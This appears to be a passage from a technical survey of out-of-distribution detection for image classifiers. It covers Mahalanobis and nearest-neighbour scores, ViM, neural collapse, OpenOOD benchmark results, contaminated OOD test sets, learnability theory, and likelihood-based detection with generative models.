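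$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\mu_k)(h_i-\mu_k)^\top.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much features vary around their own class mean in each direction. For a new image with feature $h$, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$d_k(h) = (h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k d_k(h).$$

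The inverse matrix divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. Suppose a class has its mean at the origin, with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, as many members of the class are, while almost no members would be four standard deviations away like the second.

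The score is based on the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by linking it to the softmax. If it holds, the log-density of class $k$ contains the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which is identical for all classes and cancels when Bayes' rule converts densities into class probabilities. The rest is linear in $h$, so the class probabilities have the form of a softmax classifier. The converse does not hold, because the features of a softmax classifier can follow any distribution. The distance includes the cancelled term, which grows as a feature moves away from the origin and which the softmax output cannot reflect.

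Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as using the softmax. This is good evidence that the class means are in the right places, but it only weakly supports the claim that the clusters around them are Gaussian.

Their full method has two more parts. It perturbs the image slightly to reduce the distance, much as ODIN does to raise the top probability, and it combines distances from several layers of the network. The table shows the effect of each part for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images:

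| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| With perturbation | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| With both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The plain distance beat MSP but accepted more than three times as many house numbers as ODIN. The full method's lead over ODIN came from the additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, the full method accepted 24.2% of the house numbers, compared with 59.7% for ODIN under the same restriction.

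Combining layers can also make detection worse. With BiT, a large ResNet-type ImageNet classifier, Wang and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.87 from the final features and only 0.56 when they included lower layers. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), researchers have since switched to the final features alone. The same distance can be applied to text embeddings.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

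The plain distance often misses near-OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem by splitting the distance into separate contributions,

$$d_k(h) = \sum_j \frac{\ell_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the deviation from the class mean along the $j$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the OOD images had clearly larger contributions only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In all the others the two groups looked alike, and those directions made up much of the total.

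Many uninformative directions can hide the signal from a useful one. Suppose two known classes have means at −4 and 4 along one useful direction, with variance 1 around each, and 500 other directions have the same distribution for every input. An OOD feature at 0 is four standard deviations from both means, so the useful direction adds 16 to its squared distance, compared with about 1 for an ID feature. The other 500 directions add about 500 to either total, with a standard deviation of 32. The difference of 15 is small relative to this noise, and the AUROC is only about 0.63.

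Ren and colleagues subtract the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to all the training features without regard to class:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k d_k(h) - d_0(h).$$

In the example, the class and background Gaussians agree in the 500 shared directions, so the contributions from those directions cancel. In the useful direction, the background has mean 0 and variance 17, with 1 from variation within the classes and 16 from variation between them. The OOD feature has a relative distance of 16, while ID features average about 0, so the two groups separate almost perfectly. In a similar simulation by Ren and colleagues, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1.00. Up to constants, the relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio between the background and the best-fitting class.

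On the real CIFAR pair, the AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811. The largest gain was on DNA sequences, where it rose from 0.531 to 0.690. With the plain distance, the AUROC on DNA had fallen from 0.662 after 50,000 training steps to 0.531 after 500,000, even though the network's test accuracy had risen from 82.2% to 85.7%.

Fine-tuning can make the correction unnecessary. With a pre-trained vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the relative distance raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.672 to 0.799. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.944 and the relative distance 0.931. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning leaves few directions that all images share.

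Subtracting the background term can also make OOD images harder to detect. An OOD image may be unusual in a direction that does not separate the known classes, and the subtraction then cancels the evidence. Müller and Hein's results for a ConvNeXtV2 classifier, a modern convolutional network, hint at this. With the relative distance, the detector accepted more textures than with the plain distance (33.2% compared with 30.4%), although it accepted fewer images of new object classes (28.1% compared with 30.3%).

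### Nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid assuming any shape for the clusters by keeping the training features themselves. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature to length 1, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$, and score a new image by the distance to its $k$-th nearest training feature:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

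The distance to the $k$-th neighbour is a rough measure of density, since a feature in a crowded region has $k$ neighbours close by. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding this distance matches an estimated Bayes-optimal decision. They assume that OOD features are equally likely to fall anywhere the ID density is low. This assumption is unlikely to hold for near-OOD images, because their features tend to lie near particular known classes.

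The method works badly without scaling features to length 1. Two features of lengths 10 and 20 pointing in the same direction are 10 apart, while a feature of length 5 at an angle of 60° to the length-10 feature is only 8.7 away from it. After scaling, these distances become 0 and 1, so the features pointing in the same direction are closer together, as a detector needs. On ImageNet, scaling lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

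With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29.2% of OOD images on average, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis results varied widely, with 9.2% accepted on house numbers and 83.5% on photographs of places. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour average was 54.7%, a little better than the energy score's 58.4%. The nearest-neighbour results also varied widely there, from 10.9% on textures to 78.2% on places.

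The score improves when the features come from supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away. With a ResNet-50 trained this way, the average fell to 38.5%, and clipping the activations with ReAct reduced it to 26.5%.

Sun and colleagues use these results to argue for dropping the Gaussian assumption, since the Mahalanobis distance accepted 87.4% of OOD images on the ordinary ResNet-50. But nearest neighbours do not outperform the Mahalanobis distance in general. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on different OOD datasets and found an average FPR95 of 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 48.9% for nearest neighbours.

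### ViM: adding what lies outside the main subspace

Training features usually vary much more in some directions than in others. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, finds the main directions and measures how much of a new feature lies outside them. Wang and colleagues combine that residual with the logits in four steps:

1. Move the origin of feature space to $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the output head's weight matrix, so that the logits no longer need the constants $b_k$.
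2. Find the $D$ directions in which the shifted training features have the largest mean squared values. These span the principal subspace.
3. For a new image, remove the part of the shifted feature that lies in this subspace. The length of the remainder $r$ is the residual.
4. Multiply $\lVert r\rVert$ by a constant $\alpha$, append the result to the logits as an extra "virtual" class, and take that class's softmax probability as the OOD score.

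The constant $\alpha$ is the average top logit on training images divided by their average residual, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the others. Ranking images by the virtual class's probability is the same as ranking them by

$$\alpha\lVert r\rVert - \log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(f_k),$$

the scaled residual minus the energy score. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and two images both have an energy score of 12. If their residuals are 4 and 8, their ViM scores are −4 and 4, and the virtual class gets 2% of the probability for the first image and 98% for the second. The energy score alone could not distinguish them.

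With BiT on ImageNet, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.785 for the energy score, 0.841 for the residual alone and 0.909 for ViM. The gain was largest on textures, where the energy score accepted 73.9% of images and ViM accepted 4.7%. But ViM accepted 55.7% of iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs, while a method using only softmax probabilities accepted 33.3%. These photographs had the smallest average residual of the four datasets, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures, so the residual term helped less. With a ViT, ViM was only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance (AUROC of 0.962 compared with 0.960).

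### Neural collapse

Distance scores need ID features to form compact groups, and ordinary classifier training tends to produce them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and continued after the training error had reached zero. Four things happened together:

- The features of each class gathered at their class mean, so that variation within classes shrank towards zero.
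- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The cosine between any two of them approached $-1/(K-1)$, which is an angle of about 96° for ten classes and just over 90° for a thousand.
- Each weight vector of the output head lined up with the mean of its class.
- The classifier's answer became the class with the nearest mean in ordinary distance.

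This pattern, called neural collapse, leaves large empty regions between the class means. A feature that falls there is unlike anything from training, even if one logit is well ahead of the rest. Because the output head's weights align with the class means, a detector can also use those weights in place of stored means. Two later scores, NCI and fDBD, use this idea.

The regular arrangement of the class means also helps distinguish ID from OOD inputs. A fully collapsed ID feature coincides with one class mean and is equally far from all the others, while an OOD feature may not be so distinctly closest to one mean. *MahaVar* (2026) therefore uses the variance of a feature's distances to the class means. *NECO* (2023) reports that, as training continues, the average OOD feature tends to become orthogonal to the ID class means.

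Neural collapse on training images does not guarantee collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test images. The Mahalanobis detector estimates its covariance from training features, so if these are more tightly packed than test features, it will place ordinary ID images too far from the class means. Complete collapse on the training images would make the covariance zero, which has no inverse.

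Whether more collapse improves detection is also unsettled. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two layers of the same network. The more collapsed layer had an average detection error of 69.5% over eight datasets, compared with 90.6% for the other. However, that layer was much worse for learning new classes, with an error of 84.4% compared with 57.4%. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues instead that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centres, hurts OOD detection. Both results are plausible, because tight clusters leave more room around the known classes, but a network that discards every detail irrelevant to those classes may also discard whatever would reveal a new one.

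### When the Gaussian assumption fails

The Mahalanobis distance can detect OOD images less well when it uses features from a more accurate classifier. Müller and Hein compared a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet and a ViT with 84.5%. They tested both on NINCO, an OOD dataset cleaned of images that belong to ImageNet classes. The detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the images as in-distribution with the SwinV2 and 31.3% with the ViT.

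They attribute the difference to the lengths of the features. In high dimensions, Gaussian features have nearly constant length. For example, 95% of vectors made of 1,024 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1 have lengths between about 30.6 and 33.4. The ViT's features behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts. The SwinV2's feature lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Its class variances also varied far more. On a measure of how far class variances depart from the shared variance, the SwinV2 scored 0.26 and the ViT 0.05.

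The variation causes the detector to accept short features as ID, whatever their direction. As a feature shrinks towards zero, its distance to class $k$ approaches $\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$, which is small for any class with a short mean. Plain black or single-coloured images often produce short features, so the detector can fail on images that look trivial to reject. With the SwinV2, it accepted more than 10% of the images in 10 of 17 such synthetic tests.

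Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. The SwinV2 then passed all 17 synthetic tests, and its FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three classifiers got worse. Two were ViTs from the same family as the one above, whose feature lengths needed no correction; the larger went from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third, a ResNet-50, went from 49.5% to 52.0%.

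Normalising also removes the protection against extreme inputs. Far along Hein and colleagues' line, the feature's direction approaches a limit, so its normalised distance levels off instead of growing. The results suggest that normalising is still usually worthwhile for real images.

Keeping part of each feature vector's length may work better still. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) introduces a parameter that controls how much normalisation changes feature lengths, without changing their directions, and sets it using only ID data. This beat the fixed normalisations in most settings. The paper also found that performance was related to the number of directions in which ID features vary locally and to how quickly their within-class variance falls from one direction to the next.

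### Memory, computation and training data

None of these scores requires retraining the classifier, but unlike MSP, they all need access to its features and to training images. The table gives the approximate storage each score needs for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. ViM uses a 1,000-dimensional subspace here, as Wang and colleagues recommend for features of this size.

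| Score | Numbers stored | Class labels needed | Main work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 6.2 million | Yes | One matrix product, 1,000 distances |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 10.4 million | Yes | Two matrix products, 1,000 distances |
| Nearest neighbours, all images | 2.6 billion | No | Search of 1.28 million features |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | 26 million | No | Search of 12,800 features |
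| ViM | 2.1 million | No | One matrix product |

At four bytes per number, the full nearest-neighbour list takes about 10.5 GB and the Mahalanobis summary takes 25 MB. Normalising the features adds almost no storage. Most of the nearest-neighbour list is unnecessary. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the images, reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, and measured an FPR95 of 54.3%, slightly below the 54.7% for the full list.

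They also measured the time per image, which was 7.0 milliseconds with MSP, 10.3 with the full nearest-neighbour search, 7.0 with the 1% sample and 35.8 with the Mahalanobis distance. A detector can compute the Mahalanobis distance faster by multiplying the feature once by a square root of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and then computing ordinary distances to 1,000 transformed means. That takes about 6 million multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for the ResNet-50 itself. Lee and colleagues' perturbation adds much more computation, because it requires a gradient calculation and another run of the network for every layer used.

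The covariance matrix has an inverse only if there are at least as many training images as classes and features combined, which here means 3,048 images. A stable estimate takes many more. *Don't Collapse Your Features* adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry to guarantee an inverse. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 training images to estimate ViM's subspace and the same number for the Mahalanobis detector they compared it with.

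## What image benchmarks show about these scores

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a score, and each paper chose its own classifiers, test sets and tuning images. OpenOOD v1.5, the 2023 benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, kept those choices the same across about 40 methods.

### OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark has four ID datasets, each with its own near-OOD and far-OOD test sets:

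| ID dataset | Classifier | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | The same three |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard takes 980 other classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K.

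Zhang and colleagues used the same trained networks for every score that needs no retraining. They tuned the scores on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test sets, whereas Liang and colleagues had tuned ODIN on images from each test dataset. They also removed more than 2,500 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes, and left out resized versions of two datasets from the ODIN paper because visible artifacts made them too easy to detect.

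These are the AUROCs for the scores described earlier:

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
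| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |

No score is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of the ten on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score is the best on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but falls below MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Researchers have made the least progress on near-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on MSP by 0.105 for far-OOD images but only by 0.022 for near-OOD ones.

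Changing how the classifier was trained helped more in that hard case. Training with AugMix, which uses randomly altered copies of the images, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822. Architecture also mattered, as ASH and ReAct did much worse on two transformers than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better on them.

Outlier Exposure helped mainly when the test images resembled the outliers used in training. On CIFAR-100, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 0.803 to 0.883. The outliers were ImageNet photographs similar to those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD images, its AUROC was only 0.814, below the 0.829 that relative Mahalanobis distance achieved without outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over to other OOD data therefore holds only in part.

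Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID side. A good detector should accept these images, but on ImageNet-1K the near-OOD AUROC of MSP fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most methods lost more than 0.10. Not all of the extra alarms are harmful, because the classifier's accuracy also fell from 76% to 54% on the enlarged ID set, and it may have mislabeled many of the known-class images that the detectors flagged.

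These numbers come from classifiers that were typical in 2023. The same study also tested DINOv2, a large model pre-trained on unlabeled images. With a new linear output head, DINOv2 detected OOD images better than an ImageNet-trained transformer of the same size in every comparison.

### How the feature space affects the ranking

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked why the ranking changes so much. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained vision transformer (ViT) and compared it with a VGG-13, an older convolutional network, trained from scratch. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images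 and their captions.

The AUGRC, one of the study's two main measures, is the share of all inputs that the detector accepts but the classifier gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Every accepted OOD image counts as a wrong answer. The OOD detection tests excluded ID images that the classifier got wrong, so flagging them could not improve a detector's result.

Raw values of this measure are hard to compare across datasets, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores within each test condition. A Friedman test checked whether average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, then identified the groups of scores with no significant differences among them. The scores that appeared most consistently in the leading groups were:

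| Task | VGG-13, trained from scratch | ViT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ID images | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, generalised entropy |
| Near-OOD | Energy score, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Mid- and far-OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

Generalised entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability. NNGuide uses nearby training features, fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and CTM uses the angle between a feature and a typical feature of each class. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients. Kernel PCA error measures how much of a feature is left over after reconstructing it from the main patterns in the training features.

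Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse, in which features gather at their class means. On Tiny ImageNet, the VGG-13's features were close to collapse, so a small angle between an image's features and a class mean was a good sign that the image was in-distribution. The ViT's features were less collapsed and kept more of the structure from pre-training, so class means summarised them poorly. They conclude that the learned feature space largely determines which score works, and that the score's sophistication matters less.

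GradNorm, for example, had an AUROC of 0.549 on near-OOD images with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in OpenOOD v1.5, barely above chance, yet it was among the leading scores on the ViT. However, the VGG-13 and the ViT differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The ViT's pre-training data may also have included some of the "unknown" classes. Müller and Hein's result with the SwinV2 is more direct evidence that the features matter, since normalising their lengths greatly improved detection with the classifier unchanged.

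### Known objects in OOD test sets

A benchmark can also penalise a detector for being right. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from its thousand classes. Leaving aside unclear cases, they found these shares:

| OOD test set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
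| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class names. For example, Places includes "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Other images incidentally contain an object from an ImageNet-1K class. One photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet-1K class. A ViT classified the image as "orange" with high confidence, which the benchmark counted as a missed OOD image. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct detection.

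This contamination has a large effect on measured performance. Suppose a detector ranks every true OOD image above every ID image but treats the contaminating images like other ID images. At a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, it would appear to miss about 40% of SSB-hard, and its AUROC there would be 0.79. Averaging that AUROC with a perfect score on NINCO gives 0.90, which is a fairer ceiling than 1.0 for the ImageNet-1K near-OOD column above. A detector could exceed 0.90 only by rejecting images that contain known objects.

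Cleaning the test sets also widened the gaps between methods. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, a collection of photographs of living things, FPR95 with a ViT fell by 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance.

NINCO, built to replace these sets, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, each checked by hand. The best detector on it used the Mahalanobis distance with a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Even that detector accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often misclassified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals can be recognized, since a ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K images labeled 92% of them "fur seal".

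### The "wrong questions" objection

Even with cleaner test sets, the scores may not measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that they don't. Confidence scores measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign, and distance scores measure how unusual its features for the image are.

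In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested with dogs as OOD images. The model could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5, although a person who had seen only those three classes would probably notice that a dog is something else.

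The opposite mistake occurs with ID images that show several known objects, because the classifier is often unsure which one to name. Li and colleagues compared such ImageNet images with ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes as 31,807 manually selected images from 637 other classes. The logit-based scores had an AUROC of only around 0.6.

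Li and colleagues call part of the error irreducible and estimated it by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. They treated the classifier's remaining error as the lowest that any feature-based score could achieve. With the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2, that error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. This limit is not strict, because a nonlinear score can do better than a linear classifier. In the earlier example with two class means at −4 and 4 and OOD features at 0, no linear score does better than chance, but the Mahalanobis distance separates the groups easily.

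The test of feature selection is more convincing. Keeping only the principal components that best detected a given OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But with one ViT, the selection that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so an operator who doesn't know which OOD images to expect cannot choose the right components in advance.

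Adding an "unknown" class to the classifier has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network then classified bottles and cans as unknown but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They also report that confidence scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of the textures dataset, but this example is weaker. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that images in this class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet-1K class, so high confidence on those images is correct.

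The best reply to the objection is that operators need to know whether to trust the classifier's answer, and rarely need to know which distribution an image came from. This is the goal of research on failure detection, from which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier took their measures. If an image shows several known objects and the classifier is unsure which to name, a request for human review is reasonable even though the image is ID. But when the classifier confidently calls a dog a cat, the detector accepts the wrong answer, so it fails whether the goal is to detect OOD images or wrong answers.

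The fur seal example suggests that broader training can reduce such failures. Li and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally helps, but they found that as models grew, their features improved only very slowly at separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

### When OOD detection can be learned

Whether some better method could always succeed is partly a mathematical question. Fang (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, gave conditions under which it can, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to AUROC. In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labeled ID examples and no OOD examples. OOD detection is learnable over a family of ID and OOD distributions if, for every case $D$ in the family,

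$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

Here $R_D$ is the expected loss on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the algorithm can choose from. The algorithm's expected loss has to approach that of the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$ as $n$ grows, and the same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every case.

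This is impossible if the family includes every pair of distributions, because ID and OOD inputs may overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are OOD. If the OOD inputs all lie between 0 and 0.1, they outnumber the ID inputs there by ten to one, and the best rule rejects that interval. If they all lie between 0.9 and 1, the best rule rejects that interval instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more would not help choose between the two rules.

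Detection is not always learnable even when the distributions do not overlap. For rules built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. A guarantee that assumes unlimited data may be of little use with 50,000 training images.

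The results are more positive for narrower families of distributions. Fang and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability when there are finitely many ID distributions, and conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the ID data in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work in every setting.

Their impossibility results do not rule out a detector that works well on the OOD inputs a particular system receives, and they do not cover training with outliers. The results also depend on requiring one bound for all cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax this requirement to non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of data needed may differ from case to case, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Several of the negative results then become positive. They also give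 an algorithm for every learnable case and analyze how much data it needs.

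## Density and likelihood-ratio scores for images and text

Confidence and distance scores both rely on a classifier, whose features may not capture what makes an input unusual. A density score needs no classifier or labels. A generative model learns from the training data how likely each input is, and the detector rejects inputs with a low likelihood. Bishop proposed this in 1994, reasoning that a classifier has probably had too few training examples in low-density regions to predict reliably there.

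*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the proposal on three kinds of image model. PixelCNN is autoregressive, like a language model, but predicts pixel values instead of tokens. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a short random code. Glow is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns images into Gaussian noise and back, so it can compute an image's density exactly.

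### House numbers score higher than the training images

Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean a higher likelihood. These are the averages for Glow:

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers, SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits, MNIST) |

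The gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A detector that rejects images with low density would reject most CIFAR-10 images before it rejected an image of a house number.

PixelCNN and the VAE had the same problem, and so did Glow when trained on faces or on ImageNet. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and the gap was present throughout training. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. In the reverse pairing, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

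Oddly, the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything that looks like a house number. A second paper by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), treats this as a clue to what was going wrong.

### Typical sets

The most probable outcome of a random process may be one that almost never happens. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is all heads, with a log-probability of $100 \ln 0.6 \approx -51$. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of

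$$60 \ln 0.6 + 40 \ln 0.4 \approx -67,$$

which makes it about 11 million times less probable than all heads. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. About 97% of the time, the coin gives between 50 and 70 heads and a log-probability between −71.4 and −63.2.

The typical set consists of the outcomes whose negative log-probability is close to its average, the entropy $H$:

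$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon.$$

For the coin, $H$ is 67.3, and the standard deviation of the log-probability is 2. The log-probability of all heads is about eight standard deviations from the average, so a typicality test rejects that sequence. A test that rejects only low probabilities would accept it, because it is the most probable sequence.

Images have enough dimensions for the same effect. High-dimensional Gaussian samples lie at a nearly constant distance from the mean, as noted earlier: about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ for 3,072 dimensions and variance 1. The density is nevertheless highest at the mean itself. If the mean is a plain grey image, samples will never resemble that image, although its log-density is about 1,536 nats above theirs. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm.)

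Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They estimated $H$ by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images and set $\epsilon$ by resampling held-out images. The test detected the OOD images in several of the difficult pairs, but results for the same pair varied drastically between generative models.

The test becomes much more sensitive when it averages the log-likelihoods of a batch of inputs. With 25 coin sequences, the standard deviation of the average drops from 2 to 0.4. However, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out that a detector that protects a classifier has to judge each input separately. *Trust The Typical*, the safety filter mentioned earlier, applies the idea of typicality to individual prompts.

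Typicality also depends only on the likelihood. Suppose a second source draws the number of heads exactly as the coin does but always lists the heads first. Its sequences would have the same distribution of log-probabilities as the coin's, so likelihood and typicality would both have an AUROC of 0.5, although a person would notice the difference at once. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that essentially any single-number score, even one computed from the true ID distribution, does no better than guessing on some OOD distributions.

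The correlation between successive tosses would easily expose the sorted sequences. Similarly, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that simple correlations between pixels often suffice to separate the ID and OOD image datasets in the benchmarks. A good result on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to what an image shows.

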